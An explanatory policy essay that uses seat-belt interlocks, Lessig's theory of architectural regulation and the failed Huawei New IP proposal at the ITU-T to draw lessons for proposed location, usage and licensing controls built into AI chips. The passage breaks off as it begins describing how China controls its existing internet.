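# Lessons from internet protocol fights for controls built into AI chips

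## What does it mean to build control into architecture?

Governments usually control a technology by making rules about its use and punishing people who break them. Sometimes they have instead tried to make engineers build the technology so that an unwanted use fails or leaves a record. They have tried this with encryption hardware and with internet protocols, the shared rules by which computers format, address and exchange data. In the 2020s the idea spread to AI chips, also called AI accelerators, which are the processors that run AI models' calculations. An on-chip control is any function in such a chip that reports, verifies or limits where or how people use it.

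### A law and a lock

Seat belts show the difference between the two methods, because Americans have lived under both. In August 1973 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal car-safety regulator, began to require an ignition interlock in most new cars, which kept the engine from starting until the people in the front seats had fastened their belts. The Transportation Research Board's *Buckling Up* (2004), a study that Congress requested, reports that belt use in 19 cities was about 67% in 1974 models, which had the interlock, against about 28% in 1973 models, which had only a buzzer and a light. It also reports that use then fell because many drivers disconnected or bypassed the interlock. Others complained to their representatives, and in October 1974 Congress forbade the regulator to require interlocks.

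Belt laws came a decade later. States began passing them in 1984, and observed use rose from about 14% that year to about 75% by 2002. The Transportation Research Board attributes the rise largely to the laws and to well-publicised enforcement. The comparison with the interlock is imperfect, because belts had become more comfortable in the meantime and the public was more used to them. A belt law depends on police enforcement, since a driver can ignore it and risk a fine. The interlock worked without police, but owners had the car at home and could disable the device there.

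In *Code v2*, the American legal scholar Lawrence Lessig (2006) uses seat belts as an example in his general account of regulation. He argues that four things constrain what a person does: law, social norms, the market and architecture, meaning the way the physical or technical world is built. A speed limit is law and a speed bump is architecture, and both slow cars down. To stop the theft of car radios, a state could threaten thieves with life in prison, or manufacturers could make radios that work only in one car. Law can also act through the other three constraints, as when a federal rule required interlocks in cars.

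Lessig's best-known claim is that the architecture of computer networks is code, the instructions in software and hardware, and that code regulates behaviour as law does. In *The Laws of Cyberspace*, Lessig (1998) says the two differ mainly in timing, because law punishes people after they act, while code sets the conditions under which they can act. Everyone except hackers has to comply with code. Lessig compares two university networks that ran the same basic internet protocols. At Chicago, anyone could plug a machine into a wall socket and use the internet anonymously. Harvard had added a layer of control, so only registered machines could connect and administrators could trace what each one did. In a 2000 magazine essay, *Lawrence Lessig on the increasing regulation of cyberspace*, Lessig argues that the internet was hard to regulate because its protocols were "neutral about the data,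 and ignorant about the user", and that people could change this.

Lessig was uneasy about whether governments should use this power. A restriction in the design can look like a fact of nature or a company's choice, so voters may not know whom to blame. He objected to the concealment and had no quarrel with speed bumps, which are obviously deliberate. *Architectural Regulation and the Evolution of Social Norms* takes the concern further, arguing that people think about a law before they act and officials decide whether to enforce it, whereas architecture can shape conduct without anyone noticing.

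Scholars also disagree about whether code belongs in the same category as walls and speed bumps. *Regulation by Software* (2005) argues that it does not, because software applies rules rigidly, can hide how it works, cannot be ignored and is prone to sudden failure. Sudden failure matters a good deal for chips because, unlike with speed bumps, one flaw in a lock's software can open every copy of the lock on the same day.

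### How the internet carries data

Data crosses the internet in small pieces called packets. *Internet Protocol* (Postel, 1981), written for the US Defense Department's research agency, sets out the rules for them, known as IP. The sending computer puts a header in front of each piece of data, containing its own numerical address and the destination's. It sends the packet over the local network to a router, a machine that joins two or more networks. The router reads the destination address, works out where to send the packet next, and forwards it. Further routers do the same until the packet arrives. IP treats each packet as independent, so a router doesn't need a record of the conversation the packet belongs to.

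IP also guarantees very little. It doesn't acknowledge or retransmit packets, and its only error check covers the header, not the data. Engineers call this best-effort delivery. If a packet goes missing, the computers at the two ends have to detect the loss and resend the packet, usually using TCP, a second protocol that runs on those computers.

TCP and IP belong to different layers of the internet's protocol stack, which Mueller and Yoo describe in *Crouching Tiger, Hidden Agenda*, a study of China's part in internet standards. Protocols in the bottom layers, such as Ethernet and Wi-Fi, move data across a particular kind of wire or radio link. Those in the top layers serve particular applications, such as HTTP for the web and SMTP for email. The middle layer has only one protocol, IP, and virtually all internet traffic relies on it. Engineers compare this shape to an hourglass. It lets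 an inventor introduce a new kind of radio link without consulting the people who write email programs, or a new application without asking network owners, as long as it works with IP.

Changing IP, the narrow middle of the internet's architecture, is tempting for a government that wants to control traffic because the change would affect nearly everything. That reach also makes the change difficult, since a great many people would have to agree to it.

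### The end-to-end argument

IP's designers intended it to do little. *End-to-End Arguments in System Design* (Saltzer, Reed and Clark, 1984) explains the reasoning, arguing that some functions can work completely and correctly only with the help of the applications at the two ends of a connection. The network alone can at best provide a partial version of such a function that improves performance.

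Their main example is copying a file from one computer to another. The first computer reads the file from its disk and splits it into packets, the network carries the packets, and the second computer reassembles them and writes the result to its own disk. Any step can fail because of a faulty disk, a bug in the copying software, a processor or memory error, a lost packet, or a crash partway through. A perfectly reliable network would prevent only the lost packets. To be safe, the second computer can read the finished copy back from its disk, compute a checksum (a short number that changes if the data changes) and send it to the first for comparison. If the checksums differ, they start again. Once the computers do this check, a more reliable network saves some time but doesn't make the final copy more accurate.

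Saltzer and colleagues had seen the mistake at MIT. A network there checked packets on each hop between routers, and programmers assumed that this kept their data intact. But the checks didn't cover data while it was inside a router, and a fault in one router swapped a pair of bytes about once in every million bytes. This corrupted source files of an operating system, and their owners had to compare them by hand with old printouts.

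The argument also applies to secrecy. If the network does the encrypting, users must trust it with the keys, and the data is exposed on the receiving machine before it reaches the application. The application must still check who sent the message. Applications that do their own encryption avoid these problems. *Architectural Principles of the Internet* (Carpenter, 1996), a statement of internet engineers' shared principles, accordingly makes end users responsible for confidentiality and authentication, and says that the network should hold as little information about ongoing communications as possible. It also says of the internet as a whole that "nobody can turn it off".

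A network like this gives its operators little information they can use to control traffic. A router has each packet's addresses, so an operator under government orders can discard packets to or from a given address. But the router doesn't have users' names to check against a list, and the operator can't read the data if the endpoints have encrypted it.

Saltzer and colleagues called the end-to-end argument a guideline rather than an absolute rule, and one of their exceptions applies directly to state control. They allowed that a network might encrypt all traffic automatically if its designer wanted to stop a misbehaving user or program from leaking information. The designer can't leave this function to the user, because the user is the person it guards against. Most controls that governments want also guard against the user. The argument explains why the internet's core lacks such controls,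 but it does not show that they are impossible or that a state would be wrong to want them.

### Who writes the protocols

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) maintains IP and TCP and publishes its standards in a numbered series called the RFCs. It has no formal members and charges no dues. Anyone may join its mailing lists, submit a draft or attend its three meetings a year. Alvestrand (2004), in *A Mission Statement for the IETF*, says that people take part as individuals, whatever company or government employs them, and that decisions rest on "rough consensus and running code", meaning broad agreement without a formal vote, informed by experience with working software. The standards are voluntary, and the IETF does not try to mandate or police their use. A protocol therefore spreads only if equipment makers, network operators and programmers decide to adopt it.

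Even so, Alvestrand says outright that the IETF is not neutral, and names decentralised control and user empowerment among the ideas it embraces. Mueller and Yoo note that many participants work for companies that build or run networks, and cite a finding that working groups with a larger share of such participants take longer to agree.

The ITU-T is the standards arm of the International Telecommunication Union. Twenty European countries founded the ITU in 1865 to link their telegraph systems, and it became a UN agency in 1947. It has 193 member states. Companies, universities and civil society groups can join for a fee, and they have nearly as much influence as states in the day-to-day technical work, but Mueller and Yoo note that governments make the major decisions about how the body runs. Outsiders can read the ITU-T's finished standards but not its working papers. The ITU-T was central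 to the telephone system but has been marginal to the internet. It backed several alternatives to TCP/IP, and none won lasting adoption.

The choice of forum was thus part of the dispute when Huawei and Chinese partners began taking New IP, their proposals for a redesigned internet protocol, to the ITU-T in 2019. In its *Response to "LS on New IP, Shaping Future Network"* (2020), the IETF asked the ITU-T to send such proposals to the IETF first.

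### AI chips and the controls proposed for them

An AI accelerator, such as an Nvidia data-centre GPU, performs thousands of multiplications and additions at once on large tables of numbers. Training and running an AI model consist mostly of this arithmetic, and developers of the largest models link many thousands of accelerators together. Nvidia and a handful of rivals design the best accelerators, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures most of the leading designs. To print the finest circuits, TSMC depends on machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes. Each of these stages is a chokepoint, a place that few actors control and most goods must pass through.

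Not every country can make advanced AI chips. Internet protocols have no equivalent limit, so in 1996 Carpenter could treat export controls as a secondary matter, on the ground that every country could make whatever the internet's standards required.

An export control is a law that forbids sellers to send certain goods, software or know-how to certain places or buyers without a government licence. The United States has applied such controls to advanced AI chips bound for China since October 2022. They are like the belt law rather than the interlock, because a smuggler can break the rule and risk prosecution, and the chip will run just as well once it arrives.

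On-chip controls would change that, and most designs for them build on two existing features of modern chips. One is firmware, the low-level software from the maker that starts and runs the chip. The other is attestation, a signed statement that proves the chip's identity and the state of its firmware. Typically, a server sends the chip a fresh random number, which prevents anyone from replaying an old answer. The chip combines the number with a digital fingerprint of its firmware, signs the result with a secret key inside it and sends it back. The server then checks the signature against a public key that the maker vouches for. Attestation alone doesn't show where the chip is or what it has been computing.

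Proposals for going further fall into three groups. Location verification estimates where a chip is, usually by timing its signed reply to a trusted server. Usage verification checks what computation a chip has done, such as how much training it has run or what kind. On-chip licensing makes a chip stop or slow down after a set time or amount of work unless it has a signed permission to continue.

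Members of the US Congress have proposed making location checks compulsory. The rule would then be built into the chip, as the seat-belt interlock was built into the car, and the chip's owner might have as much reason to defeat it as drivers had in 1974. What can we learn about this proposal from earlier attempts to build state control into protocols and hardware?

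## What would New IP have changed, and what control would it have given?

Huawei presented New IP to the ITU-T's advisory group on standards in September 2019, with the support of China Mobile, China Unicom and China's industry ministry. The partners submitted a contribution known as C83, and Huawei gave a more detailed tutorial. *An analysis of the "New IP" proposal to the ITU-T* (Sharp, 2020), a discussion paper for the non-profit Internet Society, quotes C83's three complaints about the current network: its designers had planned only for telephones and computers, it risked breaking up into "islands", and "security and trust still need to be enhanced". The advisory group sent C83 and the tutorial to the IETF for comment with the ITU-T's *LS on New IP, Shaping Future Network* (2019).

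New IP had no finished protocol. Mueller and Yoo read the internal ITU-T papers and Huawei's research, and found high-level plans for starting work but nothing an engineer could have implemented as a standard. Anyone describing the design has to combine C83 and the tutorial with Huawei's talks, its research papers and a separate security contribution from March 2020, and these sources are not always consistent.

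### A contract in every packet

Routers on today's internet treat most packets alike. When traffic is heavy, packets wait in a queue, and when the queue gets too long, the router drops some. Huawei argued that this was unsuitable for remote surgery, driverless vehicles and factory machinery. *New IP* (Li, 2019), a talk by the chief scientist of Huawei's American research arm, Futurewei, added holograms to these uses. A life-size hologram of a person would need 4.32 terabits per second without compression.

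Li's technical case rested on a formula for the speed of TCP, the protocol that resends lost packets:

T ≤ min(BW, W/RTT, (MSS/RTT) × (C/√ρ))

Here T is the rate at which data gets through, BW is the bandwidth of the link, W is the amount of data the sender may have in transit, RTT is the round-trip time, MSS is the most data one packet can hold, C is a constant and ρ is the share of packets lost. Because of the last term, extra bandwidth doesn't help once packet loss is the bottleneck. For a round trip of 5 milliseconds, Li calculated a ceiling of about 739 megabits per second if one packet in 100,000 is lost, and about 23 megabits per second if one in 100 is lost. The Internet Society objected that this limit applies to one variant of TCP, and that engineers had already written other transport protocols that run over existing IP.

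Li's remedy, modeled on courier parcels, was to put a "contract" between a packet's header and its payload (the data itself). In the talk's example, an application asks for its packet to arrive after exactly 35 milliseconds, at 12 gigabits per second, with tracking, and with compensation if the network loses it. Each router on the path would read the contract and handle the packet accordingly. Li advertised the result to network operators as "trackable" and "billable". A related idea would let a congested router cut less important parts from a payload instead of dropping the whole packet.

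Under New IP, a router would need much more information than a destination address. Every operator on the path could see what service the sender had requested, and could often guess the kind of application from that. But the sender's application would write the contract that requests the service, so the contract isn't an obvious tool for a government.

*New IP*, a set of slides by Durand from ICANN, the non-profit that coordinates the internet's names and addresses, argues that contracts would lead to surveillance because reserving bandwidth is expensive and operators would need to charge for it. Charging fairly means knowing which user sent what, so Durand concludes that every router would have to authenticate every packet, making "lack of privacy and population control" a key feature of the architecture. This is a forecast about how operators would run the system. They might instead have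 billed one another in bulk, or sold guarantees only to factories, without needing to identify individual users.

They might also have left the contracts unused. The IETF had already standardised two ways of giving some traffic better service, Integrated Services in 1994 and Differentiated Services in 1998. Companies use the second inside their own networks, but neither spread across the whole internet. Mueller and Yoo report that many engineers and economists blame business more than technology, because rival operators would have to agree on prices and show each other how their networks run. A contract in the packet would not have removed that obstacle. Durand also points out that the speed of light alone limits a one-millisecond service to about 100 kilometres, so some of the promised performance was out of reach anyway.

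### Addresses for people and things

IP addresses have a fixed length, 32 bits in the older version of the protocol (IPv4) and 128 in the newer (IPv6). Huawei considered 128 bits wasteful for small, cheap devices and proposed addresses of variable length. In Li's illustration, a sensor uses a 24-bit address to reach its neighbours. When it sends data farther away, a gateway adds a 104-bit prefix to make a 128-bit address.

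The more contentious proposal was to let an address identify something other than a place on the network. The router would read the type of address from its first few bits. If the address identified a piece of content, the router would send the request towards the nearest copy. If it gave a geographical position, a satellite network could choose a route based on where its satellites were at that moment. Sharp's list of the types the proposal was meant to accommodate includes "content ID" and "people ID".

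Critics found those two alarming because every router on the path can read the header. Today, an operator carrying an encrypted connection to a video site can see the site's address but cannot tell which video the user is watching. If the header identified the video, the operator could block only that video and record which addresses requested it.

Mueller and Yoo think the criticism is premature. Huawei had asked for a format that could hold many kinds of address but had not endorsed any particular kind, so someone would still have had to design an address for content or for people. They also point to Named Data Networking, a research design with American public funding, in which a user requests content by name and the packet contains no source address. Content addresses can therefore protect or destroy the reader's privacy, depending on the rest of the design.

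Huawei intended flexible addresses to connect "ManyNets", its name for the growing collection of satellite, factory and sensor networks that run by their own rules. Sharp replied that the internet already connects more than 60,000 independently run networks, and that business and policy disputes cause most failures to connect. According to ICANN, New IP could not work with existing IP equipment, so operators would have had to build it in parallel and link the two through gateways. The IETF objected that translating between the two would probably add delay and fragility.

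Whoever runs a gateway between two networks can inspect or block everything that crosses it, which makes the gateway a chokepoint. If there are few gateways, a government has only a few operators to instruct. The internet already has chokepoints, such as the places where a country's cables connect to the outside world. Whether ManyNets would have created more of them depends on how many gateways operators would have built and who would have owned them, which Huawei's plans did not settle.

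### Checking who sent each packet

A computer on today's internet can put a false source address on its packets, like a false return address on an envelope, and attackers do this to hide. Operators have been able to filter out forged packets for years, but many don't. Cui (2023), in a draft submitted to the IETF, cites measurements from March 2023 in which senders could still forge addresses from 28.7% of the networks tested on IPv4 and 34.3% on IPv6.

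Huawei proposed building the check into the network and called this "intrinsic security". The fullest description is in Huawei's *Overview New IP Networking & Intrinsic Security Framework*, which it submitted to the ITU-T's security study group on 3 March 2020. Only ITU members can access the document, but Mueller and Yoo describe its contents in some detail.

Suppose a woman posts a comment on a news site abroad. Her provider's routers would check that the packet's source address is genuine and add a code that other networks could verify cryptographically. Routers in the news site's network would check the code to confirm where the packet came from and that nobody had altered it, and would drop any packet that failed. The header would also contain an encrypted value, computed partly from an identifier for her real identity as a subscriber. This value would change with each flow (a separate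 exchange of data), so that outsiders could not link her activities. Only her provider would hold the key, so anyone who wanted her name would have to get it from the provider.

Huawei called this accountability that preserves privacy. Mueller and Yoo accept that the encryption offers some protection but still count the scheme as a loss of anonymity. They also doubt that it would deter serious attackers, who often work through computers they have taken over without the owners' knowledge, so tracing the packets would lead to the owner, who is another victim.

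The scheme did not need a new internet protocol either. Researchers at Tsinghua University in Beijing had developed a similar system for IPv6 in the 2000s, and a Chinese backbone network had deployed an improved version. In 2021 Huawei researchers published an architecture nearly identical to the one in the contribution, but for IPv6.

### One message on two networks

The table follows the woman's comment from her home to the news site. It assumes that her browser encrypts the text, as browsers usually do, and that the New IP network works as Huawei's security framework described.

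| Where the packet is | Today | Under New IP |
|---|---|---|
| Her provider's network | The provider knows which customer's line the packet came from and which address it is going to. It can drop the packet or disconnect her. | The provider has the same knowledge and powers. Its routers also reject false source addresses, and it can disconnect her at another network's request. |
| Networks in between | Operators can see both addresses and the packet's size and timing. They can drop it on any of these grounds. | Operators can also read the contract, and the name of the content or person if the address contains one. They can't decrypt the subscriber value. They have more grounds for dropping the packet. |
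| The news site's network | The operator has a source address that may be false. It can drop the packet. | The operator can confirm the source. It can drop the packet or ask her provider to cut her off. |
| The news site | The owner has her comment, an address and whatever she has entered about herself. The owner can delete the comment or block the address. | The owner can rely on the address, but gets her name only if the address includes it or her provider reveals it. |

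Her own provider gains the least, because it can already identify and disconnect her, but it would keep better evidence. Providers now reassign addresses from day to day and often share one among many customers, so an investigator who has only an address and a time may be unable to identify the sender. With an encrypted subscriber value in the header, the provider could identify her from the packet alone.

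The bigger change is that New IP would have given a receiving network the true source of unwelcome traffic and a standard way to have it stopped there. Today, the network can discard such traffic when it arrives, but it may not know the true source and has no standard way to have the traffic stopped at that source.

### The "shut up command"

The Financial Times brought New IP to public attention in late March 2020. According to Engadget's retelling, *China, Huawei propose internet protocol with a built-in killswitch*, the design included a "shut up command", with which a central point could stop any given address from sending or receiving data. Engadget added that this would be handy if China wanted to silence an activist.

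Mueller and Yoo trace the phrase to a function in Huawei's security framework meant to stop distributed denial-of-service attacks. In such an attack, someone directs thousands of computers to send traffic to one target until it can no longer serve its real users. Checking source addresses is not enough, because the computers may be using their own genuine addresses. Filtering at the target is often too late, because the traffic has already filled the link to it, so the best place to stop the traffic is close to where it starts.

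Huawei proposed an "accountability agent" in each source network. A network under attack would send a request to the agent in the network the traffic came from, and that agent would cut off the sender. Source checks make this workable, because without them the request might identify the wrong computer.

A government could use the same procedure against someone who had attacked nobody. A network under its orders could describe a journalist's computer as the source of an attack and ask the journalist's provider to cut it off. Mueller and Yoo consider this a legitimate worry, and note that Huawei's documents did not specify whether the operator would decide on each request or a machine would carry it out automatically. If staff review each request, they can refuse false ones, but a flood may do its damage while they deliberate. If a machine carries out requests immediately, it will stop floods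 quickly but also carry out a censor's requests, unless it first measures the traffic itself.

The function would add little within one country, since a government that can command the journalist's provider can already have the line disconnected. It would matter more across borders. A government that dislikes a foreign writer can block the writer's site at its own border, but readers elsewhere can still reach it. An automatic agent in the writer's own country might cut off those readers too, if it stopped all the writer's traffic and not only the traffic to the network that complained. A provider in a country with strong protections for speech could refuse to run an agent that took orders from abroad.

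The press account differed from Huawei's document. In the framework, the receiving network sent the request to an agent in the sending network, so there was no central switch, and the request targeted traffic coming from an address. Engadget also reported that New IP should be ready for testing by early 2021, and the Financial Times suggested that ITU members would soon decide whether to adopt it, although Huawei had asked them only to begin planning. But the newspaper was right that Huawei had proposed control functions, which would authenticate the source of every packet, make it traceable to a subscriber and let one network ask another to cut a sender off.

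### Could any router tell who was doing what?

ICANN's technology office published its own analysis, OCTO-017, in October 2020. In its summary of the report, ICANN says Huawei's proposals promote "a strong regulatory binding" between users and their IP addresses. This would let any router or switch along the way see exactly which user was doing what, and would make mass surveillance much easier. Websites would also have the identity of everyone who connected to them.

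This goes well beyond the framework that Mueller and Yoo describe, in which only the sender's provider could decrypt the subscriber value. One reason may be that ICANN was working from different documents. Its summary lists Huawei's blog posts, an IETF draft, conference slides and a statement from the ITU-T to the IETF as sources of hints about the design, and does not mention the security framework. The Internet Governance Project, an academic research group, reports that OCTO-017 objected to Huawei's belief that the network should set service and "security policies based on user identity", and noted that Huawei had not specified how.

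ICANN's warning would be right if routers all along the path applied such policies, because each would need the user's identity or a stand-in for it. If only the provider's first router applied them, the others could still forward packets without identifying the user. Even if every router applied them, the routers could record only part of "what" a user was doing. A router could record that the woman had contacted a news site, but it could not read an encrypted comment. With content addresses as well, it could record which article she had opened.

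The DNS Research Federation's *Standards* (2022) starts from the more alarming version. It warns that headers would hold more information about content and identity, and that binding addresses to users would expose people's browsing habits. The features could do this in combination, but Huawei had not shown how they would fit together, and some of them conflict. An address that openly identified a person would defeat the purpose of encrypting that person's subscriber value.

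Huawei rejected the criticism. According to Engadget, a spokesperson said that New IP was meant solely to meet the technical demands of a changing digital world, not to exert control, and that the technology was open to scientists and engineers everywhere. This may be an honest account of Huawei's purpose, but it leaves out part of the design, because earlier that month Huawei had sent the ITU-T a function for cutting off senders. Defence against attacks is a good reason to want such a function, but a government that obtained it could use it for something else. Openness doesn't answer the objection either, because publishing the full design of a tracking system doesn't stop it from tracking people.

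### What Huawei left undecided

The clearest freedom that users would have lost, based on the documents, is deniability. A provider whose network followed the March 2020 framework could have traced users' packets back to a subscriber, whatever its intentions. Any further loss of freedom depended on choices nobody had yet made. Engineers would have had to decide whether the accountability agent obeyed automatically, whether addresses named people or content, and which routers acted on a user's identity. Governments would have had to decide when a provider must reveal a name and whose shut-off requests it must honour.

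Huawei had not settled how much of the internet New IP was for. The first slides at the ITU-T showed TCP/IP and several other kinds of network converging into a single new one. By July 2020 Huawei was calling the project Future Vertical Communication Networks and describing it as a complement to the existing protocols, for industries such as manufacturing and energy. Mueller and Yoo say this may have been either a retreat under criticism or a realistic view of what Huawei needed. The Internet Society said the substance had not changed. The scope matters a great deal for state control, because the packet format would have applied to every user if adopted on the public internet, whereas in a factory network the subscriber is a company and most of the senders are machines, so traceable packets threaten hardly anyone's speech.

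## Why did New IP fail, and did its failure limit state control?

Huawei and its partners needed the agreement of the ITU-T's members to start work on New IP there. The members set the ITU-T's programme every four years at the World Telecommunication Standardization Assembly, and the next one was due in Hyderabad, India, in November 2020. In September 2019 the partners asked the ITU-T's advisory group to consider recommending that the assembly make the ITU-T responsible for a "top-down design for the future network". They looked for support over the next fifteen months but did not find enough.

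### Fifteen months at the ITU-T

The IETF replied on 30 March 2020, three days after the Financial Times published its story about the "shut up command". The advisory group had already met, so the IETF asked members to consider its reply while they prepared for the assembly.

More objections followed in April. In *Do We Need a New IP?*, Hogewoning gave the view of RIPE NCC, which hands out internet addresses in Europe and is one of five such registries worldwide. RIPE NCC, an ITU member, also sent the ITU a formal response. Sharp set out the Internet Society's concerns the same week.

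Huawei returned in July with a new name, Future Vertical Communication Networks, and the narrower aim of connecting industrial networks. Critics were not satisfied, and in December ETNO, the association of European telecommunications operators, sent a paper opposing the plan to the chair of Study Group 13, one of the committees that do the ITU-T's technical work. That month, according to the Internet Society, Study Groups 11 and 13 decided to accept no New IP questions as new work and to stop discussing the subject at least until the assembly, which the pandemic eventually pushed back to March 2022. Mueller and Yoo quote Study Group 13's report of the meeting, which records a "significant number of objections".

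The ITU-T's rules made those objections hard to overcome. Mueller and Yoo explain that the ITU-T approves new study questions by consensus, and that a single government can block a draft standard. The assembly can pass a blocked draft by simple majority, and some commentators had feared that China could gather enough friendly states to outvote the rest. But the assembly rarely does this, and then almost always on economic or policy matters such as tariffs. Members also have a reason to keep the consensus rule. Under World Trade Organization rules, a country that makes a technical standard compulsory must base it on a relevant international standard, and the ITU-T's standards could lose that status if it stopped seeking consensus.

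### What the IETF argued

The IETF wrote that it had seen no evidence of a need for a "monolithic" new protocol designed from the top down. The existing protocols had adapted to new networks and applications for more than fifty years, and it expected them to continue to. This put the burden of proof on Huawei, which seems fair, since replacing IP would make work for everyone who runs the networks beneath it or builds the applications on top of it.

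Huawei's case also rested on some factual mistakes. C83, the partners' first submission, claimed that the current network was designed only for telephones and computers. The IETF replied that engineers had been connecting other devices, such as sensors, for over a decade, and that these now numbered in the billions. The partners also treated satellite links as a new problem, although the IETF had published a document in 1999 on running TCP over satellites.

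For most of the remaining needs, the IETF pointed to work already under way. Its engineers had been trying to reduce delay since the 1990s. Their recent projects included Deterministic Networking, which aims to deliver packets within a guaranteed time, and QUIC, a newer alternative to TCP. Video conferencing, augmented reality and games already ran on the ordinary internet. Some of the older standards on the IETF's list had never spread across the public internet, but the Internet Society notes that banks and utilities have used such features on their private networks for years.

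In its argument about islands, the IETF used Huawei's own warning against it. C83 had warned that networks with separate protocols would need complex "translators" between them. But Huawei also wanted networks with different kinds of address to communicate with each other, and the IETF pointed out that this requires translators too, unless the networks share a common layer underneath. IP is that common layer today, and the IETF concluded that replacing it wholesale would "most assuredly create network islands".

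The IETF also disliked Huawei's way of working. While IETF engineers were writing recent standards such as QUIC, dozens of teams built working versions and tested them on the live internet, and the engineers used the results to revise the design. Huawei asked for a design to meet the needs of 2030, and nobody could test such a design at that scale in 2020.

Finally, the IETF claimed jurisdiction. It holds the copyright in the IP specifications and "change control" over them, the right to decide on revisions. Its procedures require anyone who wants to extend an IETF protocol to discuss the requirements there before another standards body starts work. The IETF asked the ITU-T not to accept such proposals until the IETF had had a chance to discuss them, and promised to treat the ITU-T's technologies the same way. But these were the IETF's own rules, and they covered changes to IP. They would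 not have stopped the ITU-T from designing a separate protocol, and the IETF admitted that it could not tell whether Huawei wanted to change IP or create a separate protocol.

The IETF's statement makes no argument about censorship and never mentions surveillance or political control. It mentions privacy once, in a list of constraints that designers should recognise. One reason may be that the IETF was answering C83 and Huawei's tutorial, not the detailed plan for tracing packets and cutting off senders, which had gone to a different ITU-T group earlier that month in a document that only members could read. Whether or not the IETF chose the technical case for this reason, it could also appeal to governments that approve of surveillance, because they can still object to paying for a network that connects badly to everyone else's.

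### The operators, the registry and the Internet Society

ETNO opposed New IP even though Huawei had designed it partly to appeal to network operators, who could have charged for guaranteed delivery. ETNO agreed with Huawei that current networks can hardly meet the needs of some new services, such as virtual reality, which tolerate very little delay. But its members had invested heavily in their existing equipment, and a new protocol might force them to replace it before they had recovered the cost. ETNO also thought the ITU-T would duplicate the IETF's work, and wanted the internet's protocols to stay with bodies that develop them from the bottom up.

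Sharp wrote more about the practical difficulties. Operators were still slowly moving from IPv4 to IPv6, and a third, incompatible protocol would have meant another decades-long migration of tens of billions of devices. Thousands of independent operators would have needed new agreements on accounts and payment. Regulators might have had to revisit their rules on competition, pricing and data protection. Sharp also doubted that building security into a standard would make people use it. The first IPv6 specification included an encryption system called IPsec, but few consumer networks ever adopted it.

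Only RIPE NCC put control at the centre of its case. Hogewoning wrote that the beliefs behind the proposal were more dangerous than its technology. In his account, central authorities would control access to the network and could signal other parts of it to block particular data flows. Huawei's security framework was less centralised, since it put a separate agent in each source network. But Hogewoning was right that it moved a decision from the computers at the ends of a connection to the network between them. He urged readers to lobby their governments' representatives at the ITU.

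Some readers were unconvinced. One commented under the article that the IETF's website was only in English, whereas the UN uses six languages, and asked whether the IETF was really an international body. Anyone may take part in the IETF, but that may not satisfy a government used to having a seat at the ITU in Geneva.

### Cost, compatibility, jurisdiction or fear?

In a letter to Futurewei, Huawei's American research arm, the US House Select Committee on the CCP (2025) wrote that the study groups rejected New IP because critics had condemned it as "authoritarian" and "dystopian".

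This view has some merit. The proposal could fail only if governments objected, and the newspaper stories gave them a reason to pay attention to a technical committee. Mueller and Yoo suspect that few outsiders would have noticed New IP without its security features. But the IETF and ETNO made their cases without mentioning censorship, and their papers alone would have given delegates enough grounds to object.

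Approval by the ITU-T would not have guaranteed that New IP was adopted. Under the consensus rule, a few frightened governments could block approval by themselves. Adoption was much harder to achieve, because private companies own most of the internet's equipment and nobody could have made them all install New IP. Mueller and Yoo recount that in the mid-1970s, when state telephone monopolies dominated the ITU-T, it produced a data standard called X.25 that worked rather like a telephone call. In the late 1980s it backed another set of protocols, known as OSI, which were complicated and took so long to finish that TCP/IP became established first. Both gained some users and then lost to TCP/IP. New IP would probably have lost on the public internet too, because of its cost and incompatibility, even if every government at the ITU-T had trusted Huawei.

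A later episode shows that suspicion could help defeat a proposal even when those other objections were weak. After New IP failed, Huawei took up "IPv6+", a label for a set of technologies that work with IPv6, many of them developed at the IETF. In 2020 it helped to set up a group at the European standards body ETSI to promote them, and more than 100 participants joined. IPv6+ avoided most of the complaints about New IP, since it was compatible with existing networks and left protocol design with the IETF. Even so, when the group asked to continue in 2022, opponents had it closed. Mueller and Yoo cite a press report that the European Commission "played a decisive role" in organising the opposition.

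Jurisdiction is harder to weigh, because it overlaps with the other causes. Some objectors wanted the IETF to keep control of IP because its engineers knew the subject, and others because they did not want governments in charge. Either way, the jurisdiction argument let delegates refuse politely, by telling Huawei to take its ideas to the IETF without accusing China of anything.

### Two readings of the motive

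In a letter, the House Select Committee on the CCP asserts that Huawei wanted New IP to replace the internet's decentralised design with a "government-controlled network" capable of mass surveillance and censorship, which would let Beijing export its own model. Part of its evidence is that Futurewei's chief scientist chaired the ITU-T focus group where Huawei promoted the idea. This shows that Huawei had influence in the group, but not what it wanted that influence for.

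China Brief's *Huawei's Global Advancement of Alternative Internet Protocols* makes a more careful argument, based on context. The Chinese government promotes "internet sovereignty", the principle that each state should govern the internet inside its borders, and Huawei had taken New IP to a body in which states have the final say. In its paper, Huawei also warned that the internet was fragmenting for technical and commercial reasons, but it left out the role of governments, including China's.

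Huawei denied that New IP had any political purpose. China Brief reports that Xu Zhijun, one of Huawei's rotating chairmen, called it "purely technical" in April 2020 and asked journalists not to politicise it. Huawei also said New IP would not lead to more centralised, top-down control of the internet. However, Hogewoning wrote that staff of Huawei and Futurewei had said several times that they saw New IP as an opportunity to make internet governance top-down. Part of the disagreement may come from the phrase "top-down", since an engineer can design a network top-down, from a single plan, without giving anyone the power to run it that way. But governance is about who makes the decisions, so if Hogewoning reported the staff correctly, Huawei's denial was at best incomplete.

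Mueller and Yoo think it equally plausible that the motive was economic. They trace most of New IP to Chinese industrial plans from years earlier. In 2013 the State Council, China's cabinet, published a plan for scientific infrastructure that included a large test network. The rationale was much the same as Huawei's later one, that TCP/IP could not meet future needs for security, service quality and mobility. Huawei eventually tested some New IP features on that network. In 2017 the State Council called for research into industrial networks with guaranteed timing, interoperable types of identifier and strong security. These features closely match the main parts of New IP.

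Huawei also stood to make money. It sells routers, and router makers' profits were under pressure because operators could increasingly do the same jobs with software on cheap general-purpose machines. New IP would have moved work from computers at the edge of the network into the routers, requiring more sophisticated and expensive routers. In the developing countries where Huawei was building networks, often with Chinese state loans, complicated equipment would also have made it harder for customers to switch suppliers.

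The industrial explanation fits the delivery contracts and flexible addresses very well. It fits the subscriber identifier less well, because a value derived from a person's identity does little to help a factory's robots respond on time. A company could also have both motives, designing a product to sell more routers and adding features it expects its government to like.

### How China controls the internet it already has

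The strongest argument against the export theory is that the Chinese government did not need a new protocol to control its citizens' use of the internet. Mueller and Yoo show that the government already does this through four kinds of law and equipment, all of which work with ordinary IP.

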